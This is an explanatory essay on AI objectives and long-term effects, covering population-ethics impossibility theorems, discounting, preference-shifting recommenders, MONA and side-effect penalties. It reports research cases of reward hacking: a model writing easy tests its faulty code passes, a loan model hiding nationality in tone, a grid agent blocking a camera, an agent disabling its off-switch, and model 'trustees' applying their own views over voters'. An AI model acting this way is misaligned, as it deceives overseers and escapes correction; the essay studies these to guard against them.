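### When a decision changes how many people exist

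Most of those later patients will exist whatever doctors prescribe today, so a planner can count how many treatments fail under each policy. Other decisions change how many people will exist. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, points out that a system allocating money and doctors' time may have to trade some people's length or quality of life against other people's fertility. Its objective then has to compare populations of different sizes.

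Comparing outcomes person by person doesn't work here. The philosopher Derek Parfit considered a society that uses up its resources, enjoys a slightly better life for a while and leaves later generations much worse off. Over a long period, the policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, so the people who suffer later would never have been born if the society had conserved its resources. If their lives are still worth living, the policy has made none of them worse off, yet it seems clearly worse than conserving.

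Philosophers therefore look for a way to rank whole populations. Suppose each of $n$ people has lifetime welfare $w_i$, where 0 is a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. Three standard views score a population as follows:

- The total view adds up everyone's welfare, $\sum w_i$.
- The average view divides that total by the number of people, $\frac{1}{n}\sum w_i$.
- The critical-level view subtracts a fixed amount $k$ for each person before adding, $\sum (w_i - k)$, so an extra life improves the outcome only if its welfare is above $k$.

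These views can disagree about a choice between 10 million people at welfare 8 and 20 million at welfare 7.

| View | 10 million at 8 | 20 million at 7 | Better population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 8 | 7 | The smaller |
| Total | 80 million | 140 million | The larger |
| Critical level, $k = 2$ | 60 million | 100 million | The larger |
| Critical level, $k = 6.5$ | 15 million | 10 million | The smaller |

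The recommendation under the critical-level view changes at $k = 6$. More accurate forecasts would not help to choose between these views, because the views use the same estimates of how many people would live and how well.

### The repugnant conclusion and the impossibility theorems

The total view implies that for any large population with excellent lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. For example, 9 billion people at welfare 0.01 have a total welfare of 90 million, which is more than the 80 million of the 10 million people at welfare 8.

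The average view avoids this but has another serious problem. A service's average rating can rise because unhappy users have left, and average welfare can rise because people who would have had good but below-average lives were never born. Starting from 10 million people at 8, adding 10 million at 6 lowers the average to 7. Adding half a million people at −1, whose lives are worse than nothing, lowers it only to about 7.6, so on the average view it is better to add the people who suffer. A critical level of 6.5 leads to the same result, since the first addition scores −5 million and the second −3.75 million. Philosophers call this the sadistic conclusion.

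A few plausible steps lead to the repugnant conclusion even without the total view. If 10 million people at a welfare level of 8 are joined by 10 million others at 5, nobody is worse off and the new people have good lives, so the change doesn't seem bad. If everyone then has 7 instead, total and average welfare are both higher and the inequality is gone, so this seems better. The 20 million at 7 therefore seem better than the original 10 million at 8. Repeating these steps eventually leads to an enormous population with lives barely worth living.

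The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius turned arguments of this kind into theorems. The simplest one in Eckersley's paper shows that no ranking can satisfy four conditions:

1. Some population of very happy, equal people is at least as good as any population with lives barely worth living.
2. Making everyone better off while adding people with positive welfare does not make things worse.
3. If enough people are badly off compared with a fortunate few, it is at least as good for everyone to have the same welfare, slightly above that of the worst off.
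4. If two populations are the same size and everyone within each is equal, the one with higher welfare is better.

Suppose the happy population in the first condition is 10 million people at welfare level 8. By the second condition, the outcome is no worse if they all rise to 9 and a huge number of people are added at 0.1. By the third, if the added group is large enough, it is at least as good for everyone to be at 0.2. By the fourth, it is better still for everyone to be at 0.3. A population with lives barely worth living is therefore better than the happy one, which contradicts the first condition.

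Other theorems use weaker conditions, so their conclusions are harder to avoid. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes one with five conditions, including one that rules out a form of the sadistic conclusion. The theorems show that anyone who wants a complete and consistent ranking must give up something that most people find plausible, but they don't show that all rankings are equally bad.

### Eckersley's case for uncertain objectives

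Eckersley concludes that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not maximise an objective that ranks every outcome with certainty. Any such objective would violate at least one of the conditions, and there is no consensus about which one to violate. The systems should instead be able to represent doubt about which outcome is better.

One way is to let the system treat some pairs of outcomes as incomparable. For instance, it could use every critical level from 2 to 6.5 and prefer one population to another only if the first ranks higher at every level. It would then treat 10 million people at 8 and 20 million at 7 as incomparable. But it would prefer 20 million at 7.5 to 10 million at 8, because the larger population ranks higher at every level in the range. Eckersley mentions a similar theory by the philosopher John Broome, in which the neutral level is vague.

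The other way is to give each comparison a probability, such as a 70% chance that A is better than B. The system could act when one option is clearly more likely to be better and ask a person when neither is.

Eckersley proves that the theorems require a minimum amount of doubt. In the four-step argument, a system that leaves comparisons open must leave at least two open, because any three would settle the fourth. If the system instead assigns probabilities to complete rankings, every ranking gets at least one of the four comparisons wrong, so the four chances of error add up to at least 100% and at least one must be 25% or more. For a cycle of $n$ steps, this minimum is $1/n$.

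Some philosophers would reply that people should accept one of the uncomfortable conclusions. Michael Huemer, for example, has defended the repugnant conclusion. Eckersley answers that it would be irresponsible to build one contested view into a powerful system while people disagree so much. That is persuasive for an AI system that serves a whole country, but less so for one that serves a private charity whose donors share a view.

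One could also object that real systems never choose between billions of barely tolerable lives and millions of excellent ones. In their survey *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) found that some impossibility theorems relevant to AI are too specific, or rest on hidden assumptions that limit their use. Eckersley accepts that the stakes are lower today but argues that the same tensions already affect small decisions. The objection still has some force, because an antibiotic algorithm hardly affects how many people will exist. Its designers can therefore learn very little from the theorems, although they may have good reason to be unsure how much weight to give resistance.

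Learning an objective from human judgements does not avoid the problem either, because people who accept all four conditions will give inconsistent answers. Eckersley adds that pooling the preferences of people alive today could lead to a "dictatorship of the present".

A harder problem is how an uncertain system should act. Suppose the system with critical levels from 2 to 6.5 is choosing between plans for a future population and treats incomparable plans as equally good. It could switch from a plan for 10 million people at 8 to one for 20 million at 7, and later to one for 10 million at 7.9. Each plan is incomparable with the one before it, but the last is worse than the first on every view. To avoid this, the system would have to remember the options it had rejected. Doing nothing or asking a supervisor also has drawbacks, since people may suffer while the system waits, and the same theorems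 apply to the supervisor. Eckersley admits that none of these strategies is ideal.

Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents whose objectives are open-ended and contain no uncertainty will almost always try to disempower others, while agents with uncertain objectives mostly won't. This would be a much stronger reason to build uncertainty into objectives, but the paper contains no proof of either claim.

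### Discounting money and discounting welfare

Even when the size of the population is fixed, a planner has to decide whether welfare counts for less because it comes later. Economists have good reasons to discount money. At 3% interest after inflation, $100 grows to about $438 in 50 years, so someone who will owe $438 then needs to set aside only $100 now. If people grow richer, an extra dollar will also do less for them than it would for people today. The Ramsey formula, a standard result in economics, combines this second reason with any discount on welfare itself:

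$$r = \delta + \eta g$$

Here $r$ is the discount rate for money, $g$ is the growth rate of consumption, $\eta$ measures how quickly the value of extra money falls as people get richer, and $\delta$ is the discount rate for welfare. With $g = 2\%$ and $\eta = 1.5$, $r$ is 3% when $\delta$ is zero. A planner can therefore discount money while giving equal weight to everyone's welfare.

The main argument against a positive $\delta$ is that pain in the future is just as bad for the person who feels it as pain today. Small rates also have enormous effects over long periods. At 3% a year, one death today counts as much as 19 deaths a century from now, or about 2.6 million deaths 500 years from now.

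One argument for discounting future welfare is that future people might never exist. A 0.1% chance of extinction each year would reduce the expected value of benefits a century away by about 10%. Discounting for this risk is still compatible with caring equally about everyone who does exist. The argument supports only a low discount rate unless the risk is high.

Another argument against equal weight is that it would demand too much. If investments keep earning returns, a small sacrifice today could benefit a vast number of later people, and each generation might have to live in poverty for the sake of the next. This is a serious objection to combining equal weight with maximising the total. A planner could answer it by limiting what any generation must give up, without treating later people's suffering as less important.

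Health planners face a related puzzle about delay. Suppose $1 million can save ten lives now, or grow at 3% a year for 24 years and then save twenty. If lives count equally at any date, waiting looks better, and it will look better again in 24 years, so the money never saves anyone. Discounting lives at the same rate as money removes the advantage of waiting. But the puzzle also assumes that the cost of saving a life never rises and that the fund carries no risk. A planner who drops those assumptions, or sets a deadline for spending the money, can avoid endless delay without discounting lives.

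Some people defend a positive discount rate because they care more about their own children and grandchildren than about distant descendants. This may justify favouring one's family, but it doesn't justify giving strangers less and less weight the later they live. It is also a weak reason for a public body to discount, because public bodies are supposed to treat strangers impartially.

In the antibiotic example, 1,000 second-line prescriptions caused 10 extra failed treatments in every later year. If this harm continued forever, a 10% discount on later patients' health would bring the total to 100, or a weight of 0.10 on each prescription. A 3% discount would bring it to about 333, or a weight of 0.33, which is enough to change the best policy to nitrofurantoin for everyone. But the total would also be 100 with no discounting if the yearly harm faded by 10% a year. Biologists can measure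 how fast resistance fades, whereas a discount on patients' health is a moral choice. If a designer combines both in a single discount factor, it is hard for anyone else to tell how much weight the objective gives later patients.

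## Remedies: longer horizons, penalties for side effects, and their risks

A longer horizon is the obvious remedy for an objective that leaves out later effects. But when a system's score depends on what people like, a longer horizon also gives the system more time to raise its score by changing what they like.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a man called Bob, whom a recommender can show conspiracy theories or leave alone. Suppose leaving him alone scores 0. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, so the first one scores −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates every further one at +100. A recommender that maximizes the total score over one step leaves Bob alone. Over three steps it gains 100 by converting him, and over ten it gains 800. If the steps go on forever, converting him scores higher than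 leaving him alone whenever the discount factor is above 0.5.

A short horizon also has dangers. In another example from the same paper, a recommender that considers only one step always picks clickbait, even though clickbait makes users distrust later recommendations. A recommender with a longer horizon avoids clickbait. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

Lengthening the horizon therefore helps with late effects that eventually change the system's own score, such as users' distrust, but not with effects that never change it, such as a drug-resistant infection in a patient at another hospital.

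### Long-run incentives in short-sighted systems

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that setting the discount factor to zero can fail to stop a system from investing in changes to people. Auto-induced distributional shift means changes that a system causes in its own inputs, for example by altering its users' interests or driving some users away. They call an incentive "hidden" if the system behaves as though the incentive did not exist.

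In one test, an agent repeatedly chooses whether to make an investment that lowers its reward by 0.5 now and raises its next reward by 1. Always investing earns an average of 0 per step, compared with −0.5 for never investing. An agent with a discount factor of 0 ignores the next reward, so it should never invest.

Agents almost never invested under ordinary training. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many agents at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With this change, agents in large populations often invested, even though their discount factor was still 0. The replacement step favours agents with high recent rewards, which tend to be the ones that invested earlier.

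Even without this outer loop, a simple algorithm called Q-learning settled on investing 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. An agent that rarely changes its behaviour mostly sees what investing earns when it has invested before, and what not investing earns when it hasn't. This makes investing look better than it is for a system that counts only immediate earnings.

The researchers tried to remove the incentive by rotating the agents through copies of the environment, so that a different agent collected the return on each investment. This worked well in the simple tests but not in a simulated news recommender, where showing an article increased a reader's interest in similar ones and readers who disliked the top article came back less often. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate at predicting clicks, but it also changed readers' interests more and the mix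 of readers faster.

Companies also run outer loops when they choose which models to keep. Suppose a company trains 50 recommenders that each predict only the next click, then keeps the one with the most active users after 90 days. None of the recommenders plans ahead, but the company's choice favours any that happen to make users more likely to stay. A reviewer who checks only a model's discount factor could miss this effect. Krueger and colleagues did not test company decision rules, so its size in practice is an open question.

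### Recommenders that shift preferences

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) measures how far a recommender might move its users' tastes. In the paper's simulation, tastes are directions on a circle, and users start near 130°. Users whose tastes are near 80° or 270° choose more predictably, so a recommender can get more engagement from them.

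The researchers scored each recommendation by the user's current tastes, their original tastes, and the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations. They used random recommendations as a rough stand-in for having no recommender. The penalised systems maximised the sum of all three scores, while the others maximised only the first.

| Judged by | Short-sighted | Long-horizon | Short-sighted, penalised | Long-horizon, penalised |
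|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current tastes | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Tastes under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon system gets 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, but users would get no value from what it shows them if judged by their original tastes. It increases engagement by pushing most users towards one spot on the circle. The short-sighted system moves them the same way, but less.

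The penalty reduces engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, a 30% drop that the paper describes as slight. The penalised long-horizon system's high sum is unsurprising, since the system was trained to maximise it. More usefully, the method worked almost as well with a model of users learned from 7,500 past interaction histories, reaching a sum of 15.52. That model overestimated the sum for an unpenalised system, at 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36, but it still ranked the systems correctly.

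A company could use this method to look for gradual shifts in taste before launching a recommender. But the researchers designed the simulation to reward manipulation, and real users are more complicated. The penalty also applies to welcome changes, such as a listener's growing love of jazz. It measures only changes in taste, so it would not detect creators leaving.

### Whose preferences should count

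A penalty for shifting people's preferences needs a starting point to measure the shift from, and Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that every simple choice has a serious flaw. Judging by people's original preferences can hold them to a life they dislike, even though it seems the safest choice. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would be unhappy as one and would come to dislike the life. An assistant that follows his original preferences urges him to become a poet and then keeps him at it, while he rates each step at −10.

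The paper compares eight rules.

| Rule for judging the system | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Use the person's preferences at each moment | It can pay to make people easier to please |
| Use their final preferences | Their earlier objections count for nothing |
| Use their original preferences | It can lock in old views, or push Derek into poetry |
| Use the preferences they would have had without the system | The system can't help them improve on those |
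| Use their preferences at each moment, but forbid any influence on them | Often the system can do nothing |
| Count only the next step | Clickbait still pays |
| Use one set of preferences chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| Require every set of preferences they could come to have to favour the system over inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

The numbers in such an example don't determine which influence is legitimate. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence look desirable, such as one where Bob is a pupil who hates his first piano lesson and loves all the later ones. The designer of the objective has to judge which kind of case it is. The researchers are still cautiously hopeful, because people help each other in acceptable ways without a general theory of how to do it.

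### MONA: acting one step at a time

Another approach gives the system no credit for later results and leaves the foresight to someone else. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In state $s$, the system chooses the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects.

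Suppose a dull notification brings one extra visit today, but the overseer expects three fewer visits later because the user will start ignoring notifications. The score is $1 - 3 = -2$, so the system doesn't send the notification. The system is never rewarded for the later visits themselves, so it has no incentive to spend weeks making users anxious about missing something.

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings designed to tempt an agent into reward hacking over several steps.

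- A language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, which its faulty programs passed. The MONA version scored lower on its own tests but wrote programs that did better on independent ones.
- A language model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then made decisions from the rewritten text. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right decision. The ordinary version learned to signal nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA version's decisions did not depend on nationality.
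- In a small grid called Camera Dropbox, an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. With a long horizon, it learned to block the camera and push in two boxes. With MONA, it pushed in one.

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) checked the grid results using data released by Farquhar's team. Ordinary training led to reward hacking 91.5% of the time. MONA never did, and it produced the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time. This confirms the published figures, but Heath did not fully repeat the neural-network training. Heath also replaced the perfect overseer with one that had to learn what to approve. The best agent trained with this overseer never hacked the reward, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and an agent that can hardly do anything has few chances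 to hack the reward. There is therefore still little evidence about how MONA performs with a realistic overseer.

MONA also reduces performance by design, because an agent won't learn a brilliant plan if the overseer can't see why its first step is good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37", which expert Go players at first took for a mistake. In early 2025, the researchers thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and meant it for much more capable ones. MONA doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as flattering a user.

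### The system's horizon and the evaluator's horizon

MONA separates two horizons that are easy to confuse: how far ahead the system optimises, and how far ahead its evaluator thinks.

| | Evaluator considers only the immediate result | Evaluator considers later effects |
|---|---|---|
| **System optimises one step** | Ratings of single answers, which can reward flattery | MONA, where later effects count if the overseer predicts them |
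| **System optimises many steps** | A recommender that maximises total clicks, which can reward changing users' tastes | Rewards for results a year later, which can reward any route to a good measurement |

People who object to short-sighted objectives usually want evaluators to look further ahead. Evaluators can do this without the AI system itself planning further ahead, and it is often safer if the system does not.

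The separation fails if the overseer's approval depends on what happened. Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on the decisions of a fixed copy of the loan model, and the hidden signals about nationality came back. They therefore prefer predictions to the hindsight feedback proposed for chat assistants. But an overseer who never looks at outcomes can't discover that their predictions are wrong. Overseers could occasionally study outcomes and revise their approval, though that would create another outer loop of the kind Krueger and colleagues warn about.

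Under MONA, the overseer catches a delayed or population-level effect only if they know to look for it. For example, an overseer who had never heard of antibiotic resistance would approve prescribing ciprofloxacin to everyone.

### Penalties for changing what an agent can do

A penalty for side effects is supposed to work even when nobody has listed the effects. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, propose one called attainable utility preservation. The agent gets a set of extra goals and loses reward for any action that changes how well it could pursue them:

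$$R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

Here $R$ is the ordinary reward, $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most the agent could earn on extra goal $i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, $\varnothing$ means doing nothing, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

In one gridworld, the shortest route to the goal pushes a crate into a corner, where the agent can't get it out. Suppose there are three extra goals, each worth 10 if the agent does nothing. If pushing the crate into the corner leaves them worth 10, 4 and 9, the total change is 7 out of 30, and with $\lambda = 0.67$ the agent loses $0.67 \times 7/30 \approx 0.16$. If pushing it sideways leaves them worth 10, 9.8 and 9.9, the agent loses less than 0.01. In the actual experiment, an ordinary agent pushed the crate into the corner, but the penalised agent avoided it. The extra goals were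 random, and as few as five were enough.

The best version of the method passed all five of the researchers' tests, but a version without a model of the future failed one that involved a delay. In that test, the agent is shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. Suppose an extra goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, with a discount factor of 0.996. Disabling the switch at once is worth 250, and doing nothing for one step is worth 249, because the agent can still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty before scaling is the difference between these values, which is only 1. It would be 250 if disabling the switch were compared with being shut down. The successful version used a model to look nine steps ahead.

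Nine steps is enough for an off-switch but not for antibiotic resistance. Even a perfect forecast wouldn't help much with a harm spread over many people. Suppose a prescribing system cures 100,000 patients a year and, as in the earlier example, each second-line prescription causes 0.01 extra failed treatments in every later year. One prescription lowers the number of cures the system can achieve by one part in ten million, so with $\lambda = 0.67$ the penalty is 0.000000067. If the drug raises the present patient's chance of a cure by 0.03, the system will prescribe it every time. Over ten years, each prescription then prevents 0.03 failed treatments but causes 0.1.

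Deterring the prescription would require a $\lambda$ of about 300,000, while in the gridworlds any value above 1 stopped the agent from finishing its task. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) presents a way to adjust $\lambda$ during use to limit the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. But the method can respond only after someone recognises an outcome as undesirable, which is hard when the harm arrives years later in other patients.

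### Rewards for keeping future tasks possible

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from the idea that side effects matter because people may want something else from the same environment later. Their agent earns an extra reward for keeping possible future tasks within reach:

$$\beta\,D(s)\sum_i F(i)\,\gamma^{N_i(s)}$$

$F(i)$ is the chance that task $i$ comes next, $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps it would take, and $\beta$ sets the importance of future tasks. $D(s)$ is 1 when the current task ends and $1-\gamma$ before that. If putting flowers in a vase would take five steps and $\gamma = 0.95$, that task contributes 0.77 before weighting, or nothing if the agent has broken the vase.

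This reward alone can make an agent interfere with people. If a person is about to eat sushi, every future task that involves the sushi will soon be impossible, so the agent has a reason to take it away. The researchers prevent this by comparing the agent with an imaginary one that has followed a default policy, such as doing nothing, from the start. They replace $N_i$ with whichever agent's number of steps is larger. Since the sushi disappears under the default policy anyway, the real agent gains nothing by saving it. In gridworld tests, the version with this comparison avoided both side effects and interference.

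Comparing with the start also helps with some delayed effects. Suppose an agent opens a door to go to the shop, and the wind will break a vase if the door stays open. Turner's method compares each action with doing nothing from that moment on. It penalises opening the door, but once the door is open, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so the method gives the agent no reason to close it. Krakovna's method compares with the start, when the vase was intact, so the agent still has a reason to close the door.

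But Turner and colleagues found a problem with comparing outcomes to what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start. In their tests, agents using this baseline saved a vase from falling off a conveyor belt, collected the reward, and then put the vase back on the belt to break, because it would have broken if they had done nothing. So neither baseline is safe in every case. It also isn't clear what "doing nothing" would mean for a search engine with a billion users.

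Future tasks could include population-level aims, such as finding a good woodworking video next year. The agent would then lose reward if the last woodworking channel closed, provided its model could predict the closure. The tests counted every possible state of a small grid as a possible goal, but in a real economy someone would have to choose the tasks, and could overlook the same things as the person who wrote the original objective.

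Both methods also measure what the agent can still do, rather than what people can still do. A chat assistant that makes its users lonelier can still answer all their future questions, so neither method would necessarily penalise it.

### Language models as judges of long-term interests

Someone still has to estimate what is good for people in the long run, and a language model could do it cheaply. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with votes on American policies. A model either predicted how a person would vote, acting as a "delegate", or judged which vote would serve the person best, acting as a "trustee".

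In one version of the trustee role, the model scored each outcome from 0 to 100 for each of the next six five-year periods, and the researchers discounted and added the scores. Suppose the scores for a voter are 40, 45, 55, 60, 65 and 70 with a carbon tax, and 60, 58, 52, 50, 48 and 45 without one. With equal weights, the tax wins 335 to 313. If each period counts half as much as the one before, the tax loses 113 to 90.

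The researchers also asked each model for its own view, without describing any voter. On contested policies such as immigration, trustee votes that gave the most weight to the long term moved towards that view.

| Agreement with the model's default view, contested policies | Delegate | Long-term trustee |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Republican voters, all models | 19% | 62% |
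| Democratic voters, all models | 92% | 86% |
| Voters earning under $50,000, all models | 54% | 76% |
| Voters earning over $100,000, all models | 73% | 78% |

On topics where experts largely agree, such as vaccination, the trustee votes usually moved towards the experts' views. For example, support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. Fulay and colleagues see this as a possible benefit. But the models' default views already matched the experts' on all of these topics, so a model that simply replaced voters' opinions with its own would produce the same results. A better test would use topics on which a model's default view is wrong.

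The voters were also imaginary, with biographies written by GPT-4o, so the study can't show whether real people would accept these judgements about their interests. The models are also now old. Still, the results show that asking a model to think long-term can change whose values it applies, and that this mostly affects people who disagree with the model. If such a model supplied the approval in MONA, the trained system could learn the same bias.

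### An order of checks for reviewing an objective

These checks begin with the written objective and end with data from the running system.

1. **Work out what a perfect optimiser of the objective would do.** If the answer is harmful, the objective is missing something.
2. **Recalculate the best decision with a much longer horizon.** A different answer means that the cut-off is deciding the outcome. Doubling the horizon may not be enough, as the liver example showed.
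3. **List the responses that the data or simulator can't represent.** This finds missing effects on growth and supply, such as training, investment and departures.
4. **Add up the effect of a million decisions.** This finds harms that are negligible in each decision and too thinly spread for a side-effect penalty.
5. **Look for ways to score higher by changing people.** Include the process that selects which version to keep, since it can reward preference shifts even when the model itself is short-sighted.
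6. **Compare the evaluator's judgements with its default views, group by group.** This detects an evaluator that replaces people's interests with its own opinions.
7. **Follow everyone who was there at the start, including suppliers.** This detects an average that rises because dissatisfied people have left.
8. **Keep a few experiments running for a year or more.** This detects late reversals and early measurements that no longer predict later results.
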